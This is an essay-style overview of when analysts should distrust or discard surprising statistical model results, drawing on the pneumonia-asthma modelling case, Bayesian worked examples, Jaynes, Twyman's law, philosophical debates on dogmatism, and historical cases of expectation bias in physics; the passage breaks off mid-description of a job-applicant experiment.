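# Discarding surprising model results because they clash with prior beliefs

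## What it means to discard a surprising model result

People who work with statistical models regularly get results they did not expect, and many discard them by overruling them, deleting the data behind them, altering the model, or leaving the analysis out of what they publish. This sometimes catches an error, but it can also throw away a real finding. Either way, the decision can affect later models, because organisations often build their next model from records that the last one helped to shape.

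A project on pneumonia shows most of the difficulties. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and their partners wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, since home treatment would cost less and most patients would prefer it. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model that predicted from a patient's findings on arrival whether that patient would die. The researchers used records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals in the MedisGroups database; about 11% of the patients had died. They built the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

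Only some of the models were easy to read. Logistic regression gives each patient characteristic a weight, which a doctor can inspect. A neural network spreads what it has learned over hundreds of weights that mean nothing individually. The team also tried a rule learner, a program that writes if-then statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes it in detail. One of the program's rules predicted high risk for any patient whose systolic blood pressure was below 60. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, later recalled that one night the program produced a much odder rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*).

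Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors said it was probably a real pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals treat them as high-risk, admit them at once and may send them straight to intensive care. The doctors suggested that this care works so well that asthma patients die less often than other pneumonia patients.

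Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a newer type of model to the same records and found the pattern again. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, adjusted for the other recorded risk factors and found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma. The pattern is therefore solid, but the explanation is a little less certain, because it rests on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals work and none of these accounts reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care.

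Acting on the rule would have been dangerous because the plan was to send low-risk patients home. A model that had learned the asthma pattern could have recommended withholding the care that made patients with asthma low-risk. The plan relied on an assumption, which Cooper and colleagues stated openly, that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They could not test this with their data because every patient in the database was an inpatient. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home could have tested it, but they judged such a trial unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

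The team chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients, although it was slightly less accurate on the MedisGroups data. Caruana and colleagues put the neural network about 0.02 ahead there in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. On another pneumonia dataset, the gap was 0.86 against 0.77. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but an analyst could find the weight and change it. The team worried that the neural network had learned other patterns that nobody could see. That worry looks reasonable in hindsight, because the 2015 model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had not noticed these patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause. However, the claim that the neural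 network had learned the asthma rule is inferred from the shared data, and the team discarded the neural network largely because of another model's output.

### Four explanations of a surprising output

A surprising result is a model output that the analyst considered improbable before seeing it. A prior belief is what the analyst thought likely beforehand, expressed as a probability where possible. A doctor who would have given the asthma rule one chance in fifty had a strong prior belief against it, and would have been surprised by it whether or not it was true. Surprise depends on what a person expected as well as on the output, so it does not show what produced the output. The pneumonia records contain an example, or at least a good candidate, for each of four explanations.

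A surprising result may come from a fault in the code or the data. In a graph from Caruana and colleagues' model, patients with a heart rate of zero appeared to be at lower risk than those with a slow heart rate. This odd result was useful because it led the researchers to discover how the hospitals' records had been coded. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120.

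A pattern can also arise by chance. In the same model, the risk of death rises steeply from the mid-sixties, levels off at a very high value and then appears to drop after age 100. Very few patients were over 95, and the uncertainty at those ages was wide enough that the risk could have stayed flat. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably not real, though they added in a footnote that people who reach such ages may be unusually robust. In slides called *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana lists the drop as a problem to fix by enforcing monotonicity, which prevents the predicted risk from falling as age rises. This constraint builds a prior belief into the model, and the belief is sensible unless the footnote is right.

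The asthma rule is a real association, but it does not support the intended decision. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict how many of its customers will die given the care they actually get. The asthma pattern makes the model more accurate for that purpose and should stay in. But the predicted risk is wrong for deciding whom to admit, because asthma patients' lower death rate is partly a result of their being admitted.

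Finally, the output may reflect a real effect, in which case the analyst's belief has to change. The 2015 model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, with fairly tight error bars, and Caruana and colleagues wrote that it "may be real". They suggested that many patients had retired at about 65, which could have changed their activity, their insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. If that is right, a doctor deciding on admission should take the jump seriously, because a patient who comes in late is in more danger whatever the reason for the delay. But Caruana and colleagues offered this as one possible explanation, and listed overfitting (fitting a model to the accidents of one sample) and unmeasured variables as other possible explanations for details of this kind.

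A modelling error is a fault in data, code, model or interpretation that produces an output that does not match reality. The heart-rate graph is an example, and so is the drop after 100 if it is only noise. The asthma rule becomes a modelling error when someone reads it as advice about who can go home. We therefore often can't say whether a result is wrong until we know what it is for.

### Checking, overriding, dropping and editing

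Checking a result means keeping it while looking for a reason to believe or disbelieve it, as the Pittsburgh team did when they took the rule to the doctors. Discarding begins with any step that stops the result from counting as evidence, and some of these steps go much further than others.

An override is a human decision that replaces the model's output or recommendation in a particular case. A doctor who admits an asthma patient whom the model rates as low-risk has overridden it for that patient, but the model will still rate the next such patient as low-risk. Dropping data has a wider effect, because every model later built from the reduced file will lack those cases. Editing the model changes its output for every patient it scores afterward. An analyst who dislikes a result and does not report it has also discarded it, and this may be the hardest kind of discarding for outsiders to detect.

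Caruana and colleagues list different kinds of repair for the asthma problem. Retraining the model without the asthma patients drops data. Removing asthma from the list of patient characteristics, or setting its weight to zero or a positive number, edits the model by hand. Another repair is to mark every asthma patient in the records as having died, so that the model learns to treat them as high-risk, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this confuses intensive care with death. Caruana later argued for keeping such variables in a model where people can see and correct their effect, rather than simply deleting them.

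### From one model's output to the next model's data

A program trains a model by going through past cases with known answers, called labels, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to those labels. In the pneumonia data, the label was whether the patient lived. Cooper and colleagues counted patients as dead if they died within their first 60 days in hospital, and as alive if they had left the hospital or were still alive there after 60 days. Retraining repeats the process on newer records, usually because patients, treatments or recording habits have changed.

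The label depends on both the patient's condition and the care they receive. Suppose a hospital uses a model that has learned the asthma rule, and it rates a new asthma patient as low-risk. The doctor may follow the model and send the patient home. If the patient dies at home, a database of inpatients like MedisGroups will not include the death. Statisticians call labels selective when they can observe outcomes only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. Or the doctor may override the model and admit the patient, who gets intensive treatment and recovers. The hospital then records a survival, so the doctor's correct decision strengthens the link between asthma and low risk in the next model's training data.

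A feedback loop forms when decisions made with or against a model change the data used to build its successor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a harmful case of following the model, in which a prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts and so looks accurate afterwards.

Lengerich and colleagues provide direct evidence for one link in this chain, the one from care to data. They compared three sets of intensive-care records that together span three decades at one hospital system. High blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, was associated with much higher mortality in the oldest set but only slightly higher mortality in the newest. For creatinine, another kidney marker, the newest records showed the highest risk in patients with moderately raised levels. Risk fell sharply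 for those with the worst levels, and the fall coincided with heavier use of continuous dialysis. A model trained on the new records would therefore learn different things about kidneys from one trained on the old records, although the biology is the same. These shifts show that clinicians' decisions affect what models learn, but they came from general changes in medical practice, so they don't show what overriding a model would do.

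### The opposite failing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. For example, a doctor who knows the danger of asthma might still send a patient with asthma home because a model rates the risk as low. The report finds evidence of this bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, with effects that vary by task, interface and accountability.

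Several papers discuss this alongside the opposite failing, relying too much on a model. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for when people discard an algorithm in favour of their own judgement despite evidence for relying on it, and *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) has a similar entry under "automation distrust bias". *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposites, with aversion leading people to comply too little and automation bias leading them to comply too much. It suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which will dominate.

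Discarding surprising results overlaps with algorithm aversion, but the two differ in scope. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on algorithms in general, or at least on a whole system, while someone who discards a surprising result is reacting to a single output. Someone can accept a model's advice ninety-nine times and reject it the hundredth time because the answer looks odd. If the accepted and rejected advice differ mainly in whether they matched what the person already believed, the pattern is selective adherence. It can lead the same person to approve wrong outputs that look familiar and reject correct ones that don't.

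### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that when a model result contradicts a belief based on long experience, the result is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery, so the analyst should hold it back until it passes extra checks.

Analysts can also check expected results as carefully as surprising ones. *Error detection bias in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes from experience how analysts tend to look for coding errors when a result surprises them. This uneven checking misses errors that happen to produce the expected answer.

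The remaining position is to follow the model unless there is a specific reason not to, such as a fact about the case that the model lacks. A feeling that the output looks wrong is not enough, because human overrides may on average be worse than the outputs they replace.

The pneumonia case doesn't settle which of these views is right, because it offers some support for each. The asthma rule was caught because it clashed with prior belief. The patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unnoticed for twenty years in models that nobody had examined closely enough. The doctors also had a specific reason for keeping the asthma rule out of admission decisions, namely that they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

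Much therefore depends on how often surprising results turn out to be wrong, because distrusting them does more harm the more often they are right. It also matters whether people who overrule a model usually have relevant information that it lacks. If they are mostly reacting to unfamiliarity, the case for following the model is stronger. Overrides also affect later data, so a good decision today can become a misleading label next year. The last disagreement is over whether tests can settle the matter without relying on prior belief. Caruana and colleagues proposed training on a fresh sample of patients to see whether a second jump in risk, at about age 86, would persist. That is a fair way to check whether the jump arose by chance, but the asthma rule would pass the same test in any hospital that treats asthma patients well.

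## The case for distrusting surprising results

A surprising model result may reflect a real effect or a mistake. If real effects of that kind are rarer than mistakes that look like them, a mistake is the more likely explanation, and an analyst who takes such results at face value will usually be wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how common each is, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine those rates.

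### Bayes' rule with room for error

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over every hypothesis that could explain it.

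Suppose an analyst thinks an effect has a 2% chance of being real. A sound analysis would show the effect 80% of the time if it is real and 1% of the time if it is not, through chance variation in the sample. The analyst runs the model and the effect appears. If every analysis were sound, the probability that the effect is real and appears would be 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, and the probability that it is not real but appears anyway would be 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The probability that the effect is real would then be 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.0098), or about 62%.

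But analyses can go wrong. Suppose that 10% of analyses like this one contain an error, and that a broken analysis shows the effect 20% of the time, whether or not the effect is real. (These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them.) The output now has three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Calculation | Score | Probability after the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analysis, real effect | 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.0144 | 33% |
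| Sound analysis, chance | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.0088 | 20% |
| Broken analysis | 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.0200 | 46% |

The probability that the analysis is broken has risen from 10% to 46%, making error the leading explanation. The probability that the analysis is sound and the effect is real is only 33%. (A broken analysis can also point to an effect that happens to exist, but that adds less than one percentage point.) Still, the analyst initially gave the effect a 2% probability, so the result has made it far more believable. On these numbers, the argument is a reason to hold the result back and examine it, but not to treat it as worthless.

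The same rule explains why a surprising result might deserve more checking than an expected one. If the analyst had given the effect a 50% chance beforehand and the other numbers were unchanged, the same output would leave only a 5% probability that the analysis was broken. The surprising result is about nine times as likely to come from a broken analysis, so an hour spent looking for errors is more likely to find one.

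Suppose the analyst then runs a check that catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The score for a broken analysis falls from 0.020 to 0.004. The probability that the analysis is sound and the effect is real rises to about 53%, with chance at 32% and error at 15%. Chance is now the most likely alternative explanation, and the analyst needs fresh data to test it because searching the code further can't rule it out.

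The estimate depends mostly on how often analyses are broken and how often a broken analysis produces this particular output. If 30% of analyses were broken instead of 10%, the probability, given the output, that the analysis is sound and the effect is real would fall from 33% to 14%. If a broken analysis produced this output 2% of the time instead of 20%, that probability would rise from 33% to 57%. An analyst who says "it's probably a bug" should therefore ask what sort of bug would produce this result, since many bugs can double a total but few would produce a small bump at one specific age.

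### How startling data revive the hypothesis of error

The argument is much stronger when the effect is extremely improbable to begin with. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. A 1954 report on telepathy research described Gloria Stewart's attempts to guess cards she could not see, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Over 37,100 guesses, luck alone would give about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that.

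Jaynes calculated that if luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations for Mrs Stewart's results, anyone who didn't start with a tiny prior for telepathy would end up giving it a probability that begins with more than 100 nines after the decimal point. He remained unconvinced because other explanations fit the data just as well. Someone may have kept poor records, Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the experimenters may have left out her bad days or made the whole thing up. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes, and considered each more likely than telepathy.

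E. T. Jaynes put his prior probability for telepathy at about one in ten billion. To estimate it, he used a method from the statistician I. J. Good: he assumed that telepathy and luck were the only possible explanations, and worked out how much evidence would leave him undecided between them. The chance of some error or trick in such an experiment is surely higher than one in a million. But even at one in a million, if error and telepathy predict the data equally well, error is still 10,000 times more likely than telepathy after the data come in. Another 37,100 guesses under the same conditions would not change that ratio. They would make luck an even worse explanation, and most of the probability that luck lost would go to error.

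Jaynes therefore concluded that sensational reports defeat their own purpose, and noted that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had said the same about miracles in the 1810s. To persuade a sceptic, the experimenters have to make error less probable than telepathy, which more data from the same experiment can't do.

Another of his examples, in *Multiple hypothesis testing*, shows when a run of surprising results should make someone suspect a fault. An inspector believes that either a third or a sixth of the parts in a box are defective, and thinks a sixth is ten times more likely. She also allows one chance in a million that the machine has failed completely and is turning out 99% defective parts. She tests the parts one at a time, and every one is bad. Over the first seven parts, "a third" becomes more likely. After that it becomes less likely, and by the eleventh bad part she should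 think it more likely than not that the machine has failed. If she had left that possibility out, fifty bad parts in a row would have made her almost certain of the absurd conclusion that only a third of the box was defective.

Jaynes described the idea that a machine is broken as a dead hypothesis that only extreme, unexpected data can revive. In his example, the hypothesis never recovers in the long run if fewer than about 79% of the parts the machine makes are bad. After a mild surprise, an analyst should still mostly consider the ordinary explanations.

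Jaynes also saw that this kind of reasoning can lead people to reject true claims. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore because stones falling from the sky seemed to make no sense to anyone who knew mechanics. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for estimating the frequencies in a signal, which improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought colleagues would have believed a claim of 50% at once, but they found it easier to believe that he and Bretthorst were charlatans. The two men won them over by giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

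In both cases, people reasoned sensibly from what they knew and still rejected something true. They changed their minds after seeing evidence that was hard to explain as error or fraud.

### Twyman's law

People who run online experiments have a rule of thumb called Twyman's law, after the media researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Ron Kohavi, who worked on such experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, recalls in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* that he invoked the law many times when colleagues presented extreme results, and that about nine times in ten they found a fault that invalidated the result. His estimate is from memory and covers only extreme results, so it is weak evidence about milder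 surprises.

The law works well in this field partly because companies run so many experiments that they can estimate a prior from their own records. In *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi gives the example of sessions per user, a measure of how often people return to the search engine Bing. Hardly any experiment changes it. From thousands of experiments, he suggests treating the true effects as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A real improvement of 2% would lie eight standard deviations from the centre of that curve, so even a rare logging fault would be a better explanation for such a result.

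However, the bell curve, taken literally, gives a real improvement of 2% a probability of less than one in a trillion, and no company has enough records to support that figure. If 3,000 experiments had produced no effect of that size, such effects would probably occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Any lower estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Twyman's law is still good advice for such a result, but an analyst who puts the trillion-to-one figure into Bayes' rule makes the result almost impossible to believe before anyone has investigated it.

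Kohavi also shows how much the prior matters even when an experiment runs correctly. If only one idea in 500 works, and tests detect 80% of real successes but wrongly pass 5% of failures, he calculates by Bayes' rule that an idea that passes has only a 3.1% chance of being a real success. He puts Bing's usual success rate at about 10–20%, for which the same calculation gives 64–80%. In later slides, Kohavi (2022) recommends demanding stronger statistical evidence for surprising results, and repeating the experiment and combining the runs, so that the first result still counts even if it wasn't trusted alone.

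### The dogmatism paradox

A prior belief can lower the weight of a surprising result, and an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke seems to permit ignoring the result altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces the argument to a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1972, which Gilbert Harman later reported. If I know that something is true, then I know that any evidence against it must be misleading. I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading. So once I know something, I can ignore all future evidence against it.

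The conclusion is plainly wrong, though each step looks reasonable. Suppose a woman knows her car is in the car park, and a reliable colleague tells her he has just seen a tow truck take away a car exactly like it. By this reasoning, she can dismiss his report, and even a phone call from the towing company, without going to look.

Harman answers that new evidence can take away the knowledge the argument depends on. The woman knew where her car was until her colleague spoke to her. Once he has spoken, she no longer knows this, so she can't use it to show that he is mistaken. The analyst in the worked example is in a similar position. She was 98% confident that there was no effect before she saw the output, and she should be about 66% confident afterwards. It would be a mistake to judge the output as though she were still 98% confident.

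Harman's reply leaves two gaps that matter to anyone who discards surprising results. One is that it does not apply to evidence too weak to undermine what someone knows, so a dogmatist can go on ignoring every such piece of evidence.

The philosopher Rachel Fraser considers it circular to discard data for looking implausible, because researchers use their belief about the answer to select the data that then support it. Her example is the physicists Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher, who measured the charge of the electron with tiny charged droplets. They discounted some drops whose values fell well outside the plausible range. This gave Millikan a more precise answer, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1923. In 1978, Gerald Holton went through the notebooks and found a great deal of contrary data that Millikan had not reported.

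The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defends Millikan, using the analogy of a jigsaw. If a few pieces from another jigsaw are mixed in, you can recognise them because the other pieces fit together without them, and you see the picture better once they are gone. This is a fair point when most of the evidence is strong and the exceptions are few. But an analyst who discards results only because they don't fit can't then cite the consistency of the remaining results as further evidence. She needs some other sign that the discarded results were faulty, such as a record of a broken instrument.

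### Kelly's defence of looking harder

Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argues that looking harder at unwelcome evidence is very different from dogmatism. He starts from a 1979 study in which the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same mixed set of studies to people who disagreed about whether capital punishment deters murder. Each side came away more confident. The participants had looked harder at the studies they disliked and found problems with them, many of which were genuine.

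Kelly explains the difference with two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogues. Cebes doesn't believe in immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument for them. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, he suspects a mistake for the same reason, but he goes through the argument line by line and finds a word whose meaning changes halfway through. Both reject the argument, and neither would have done so without his prior belief, but only the second has found something wrong with it. He looked for the flaw because of his belief, but it would be just as good a reason to reject the argument for someone who hoped it was sound.

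An analyst who thinks a surprising result must be a bug might delete it without checking. The same suspicion could instead lead the analyst to search the code and find that it has counted some patients twice.

Kelly applies the same reasoning to rival explanations. People who dislike a finding are more likely to think of another explanation for it, and a good alternative weakens the finding's support for the original explanation. The doctors who explained the asthma rule by the care that asthma patients receive did something like this. Kelly also points out that scientists spend far more effort on anomalies than on results that fit the accepted theory, and he doesn't think this is unreasonable. Their time is limited, so they have to make a practical choice about how much of it to spend on each piece of evidence. That choice is separate from how far to believe the evidence, which depends on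 what the evidence supports.

*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. He does defend it, but he rejects the idea, which Lord, Ross and Lepper had accepted, that people with a well-founded belief may simply give less weight to studies that contradict it. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree. If you believe the first one you meet and then discount the other, your opinion depends on which one you happened to meet first. Kelly thinks the order in which evidence arrives should not matter in this way.

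Kelly also thinks that people who know they examine unwelcome evidence more closely should correct for it. Someone who has spent years finding many faults in unwelcome evidence and few in welcome evidence has a biased sample of the faults that exist. Kelly concludes that such a person should be less confident in long-held beliefs, even if every fault they found was real. If an analyst's prior belief has survived many surprising results, it may have survived partly because of how she checked them.

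Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whatever order the results arrive in, because each new result also changes how likely the earlier ones are to be correct. Kelly's point about order therefore doesn't count against the worked example, even though Bayes' rule also gives a surprising result less weight when the prior is low. Suppose a second analysis, with its own data and code, shows the same improbable effect. The probability that the effect is real rises from 34% to 93%, and the probability that the first analysis was broken falls from 46% to 7%. An analyst who had written off the first analysis as broken and never went back to it would miss both changes.

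### Counting a surprise twice

People can also go wrong by counting the same surprise more than once. In the worked example, the analyst begins with a 10% probability that the analysis is broken, and the surprising output raises it to 46%. That figure already accounts for how surprising the output was. Suppose she then distrusts the result further because she gave the effect only a 2% chance, and reruns the calculation with 46% as the starting probability of error. The probability that the analysis is sound and the effect is real drops from 33% to 8%, and another round brings it down to about 1%, even though she has no new evidence.

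The mistake is easy to make because the two steps can happen days apart or be taken by different people. One colleague says that the model has been giving strange outputs, and another cites this as a reason to ignore the output that prompted the remark. A team can protect itself by asking what its low opinion of the model is based on. A separate test or a known fault in the data is new information and should lower trust in the result, but the result itself is evidence the team has already used.

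One surprising output can justify trusting other outputs less. If it suggests that a data file is corrupt, the analyst should be more suspicious of every other output that depends on the file. The analyst should then calculate separately how likely the next output is to be wrong, starting from the higher probability of error.

### Discarding results one at a time

The weak evidence that Harman's answer doesn't cover can add up to a great deal. Suppose an effect again has a prior probability of 2%, and five independent analyses each give a result that is three times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not, after allowing for possible errors. By Bayes' rule, each result triples the odds that the effect is real, which start at 2 to 98, so five results multiply them by 243. The probability rises from 2% to 6% after one result, then to 16%, 36%, 62% and finally 83%.

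Now suppose an analyst looks at each result separately. The first raises the probability that the effect is real from 2% to 6%. That is still very unlikely, so she discards the result and goes back to 2%. She does the same with the other four. Each time, she is right that the effect is probably not real given that result alone. But after all five she still puts the probability at 2%, when together they support 83%.

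This can happen in an organisation without anyone being careless. Five analysts might each get one odd result and sensibly decide that it isn't worth reporting. Kohavi advises people not to share "interesting" results from experiments that are too small to be trustworthy. That protects readers from being misled by a single weak result, but the results can't be combined later unless someone records them. An analyst can record a result without acting on it or publicising it.

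The 83% figure assumes the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the effect is real, one result doesn't help predict the others. A shared bug breaks this assumption. If all five analyses read the same corrupt file, for example, it could produce the same false pattern in each. If the first result completely determines the other four, all five provide no more evidence than one, and the probability should be 6%. Real cases usually fall between these extremes, since analyses often share some but not all of their data or code.

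In the first worked example, two fully separate analyses raised the probability of a real effect to 93%. If the second analysis instead uses new data but the same code, and any bug in that code would produce the same output again, the probability of a real effect reaches only 38% and the probability of a bug rises to 63%. The second result almost rules out chance, but it does not help distinguish a real effect from a bug.

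Jaynes made a similar point about his own calculation for Mrs Stewart, which treated every guess as independent. He wrote that after a few hundred guesses with too many correct answers, anyone with common sense would suspect an unknown systematic cause and expect the excess to continue. Correct answers in the remaining guesses would then be less surprising than the calculation assumed, though he did not think this would change his conclusion. The asthma pattern also appeared in a second kind of model, which makes a bug in the original program unlikely. But both models learned from the same hospital records, so their agreement could not rule out a fault in the records.

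## The case for checking expected results as hard as surprising ones

A wrong result can look ordinary. If an analyst expects an effect of about 1.5 and a coding mistake turns a true effect of 3 into an estimate of 1.5, nothing in the output prompts a second look. Asymmetric checking means looking harder for errors in unexpected results than in expected ones. Its critics can accept the Bayesian reason for suspecting surprising results, but they object that expected results go unchecked, so the errors that survive tend to agree with what analysts already believed.

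### Errors that land where the analyst expected

The post *Error detection bias in research* gives an example from medical research. Suppose researchers expect a relative risk of about 1.5, meaning that exposed people get a disease one and a half times as often as others. They would accept any estimate between 0.9 and 2.0 without much thought, and suspect a mistake outside that range. If a coding error shifts the estimate but leaves it inside the range, the researchers check casually and probably miss the error. If the error pushes the estimate outside the range, they search hard and are more likely to find it. The error does the most harm when the true value lies outside the range and the error pulls the estimate back in, because the researchers then lose a real discovery without knowing it.

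If this is right, published papers should contain more errors when their results match what the authors expected. The post's guess is that coding errors, many of them trivial, affect results in at least 20% of published studies. A commenter adds that a program can have several small bugs, some raising the answer and some lowering it. An analyst who fixes bugs only until the answer looks right will fix more of one kind than the other.

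The statistician Andrew Gelman made an error of this kind in a paper he co-authored, which concluded that Democratic candidates in the United States could win votes by moving slightly to the right on economic policy. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, describes how an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, tried to replicate the paper five years later and discovered that Gelman had the sign wrong on one variable. Gelman told readers to consider everything in the paper's crucial section wrong until proved otherwise. He explained that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which lead you to search for the problem, but these had "seemed perfectly reasonable".

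Nuzzo also reports two broader studies. The first, from 2004, followed three molecular biology laboratories through 165 experiments. When results did not match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment 88% of the time, and they gave matching results little or no scrutiny. However, experiments do often go wrong, and we can't tell from this figure how often the scientists were right to blame them. The second study, from 2011, analysed more than 250 psychology papers and found that over a tenth of the p-values were incorrect. Among the mistakes large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant, more than 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. Checking unexpected results harder than expected ones would produce this pattern, but so would journals that prefer significant results.

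### Feynman's story about the electron

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known example. Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that each later measurement was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at the right value. He thought physicists had looked for a reason to reject a number well above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when they got one close to it.

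Feynman gave no source, and the published values don't show a slow climb. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects as many of them as its compiler could obtain. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917. An X-ray measurement gave 1.5924 in 1928, and later experiments gave 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931, the last slightly above the modern value of 1.6022. The article lists only two experiments using other methods that seem tied to Millikan's low value, and the error range of one of them includes the modern value. It has no measurements between 1917 and 1928, so it can't rule out that someone got a higher number in those years and never published it.

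Physicists also argued about the discrepancy in the open. *The Charge of the Electron*, a 1935 article quoted by DavePhD on the forum Skeptics Stack Exchange, reports that physicists in 1929 generally accepted Millikan's value as accurate to one part in a thousand. By 1935 they had two rival values that differed by more than seven parts in a thousand. They had trusted Millikan's figure too much, but they did not hide the evidence against it by adjusting their own results towards his.

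*Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the American standards institute NIST, explains how physicists found the error in Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. They measured the charge needed to deposit one mole of a singly charged substance from a solution, then divided it by the number of atoms in a mole to get the charge of one electron. They got the number of atoms from X-ray measurements of crystals, so their method did not depend on the viscosity of air, as Millikan's did. The result was 0.6% above Millikan's, a gap 14 times his stated uncertainty. In the late 1930s, physicists traced most of the gap to his viscosity figure, which came almost entirely from a measurement by one of his students. With a corrected figure, Millikan's own data agreed with the new value.

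The history supports a weaker claim than Feynman's. A wrong value for the viscosity of air gave a plausible answer, and the error became clear only when physicists used a method that did not depend on it. Discarding odd drops, as Millikan did, could not have helped, because the error affected every drop.

### Better examples from physics

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes cases that fit Feynman's explanation better than his own story does, though it does not discuss that story. In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that describes its magnetism. Their models predicted 1, and they measured 1.02, give or take 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported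 a value between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that made their value too high and left the ones that made it too low.

The physicists Nichols and Hull, who first measured the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found several mistakes in their calculations, including logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected results differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had moved their result away from the theory.

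Published values of some physical constants also cluster by period. Measurements of the speed of light stayed around one number for years and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. *Not Normal* (2016) reports that physics measurements are more likely to agree if they were published close together in time, a pattern it does not find in medical data. But physicists who work in the same years may also share instruments and inputs, which would make their results agree even if everyone checked expected and surprising results equally hard.

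Jeng cites a 1978 review by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal of 21 studies in which human observers recorded responses that machines also recorded. Across roughly 140,000 observations, about two-thirds of the observers' recording errors favoured their hypothesis. The observers may have made more errors in that direction, or they may have made equal numbers in both directions and caught fewer of those that favoured their hypothesis. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to hold the mistake constant and vary only the result it produces.

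### An experiment on job applicants

In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) did this inside a data test that the World Bank gave to applicants for research positions in 2024 and 2025. Of the 1,171 people who started the test, 1,036 agreed to share their answers for research.

The applicants first read the results of six trials of programmes that match teaching to each pupil's level. In all six, the programmes had raised test scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The applicants then guessed the effect of a similar, hypothetical programme, and more than 87% chose a figure in that range. Next they received pupil data from 480 schools in two states, and estimated the programme's effect in one state and then in the other. The data dictionary listed 99 as the code for a missing test score.

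Applicants who removed the 99s would find almost no effect in either state, while those who failed to remove them would find an effect of about +0.15 in one state and −0.16 in the other. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each applicant saw first, so some applicants who made the mistake began with a result that agreed with the six trials and others began with one that contradicted them.

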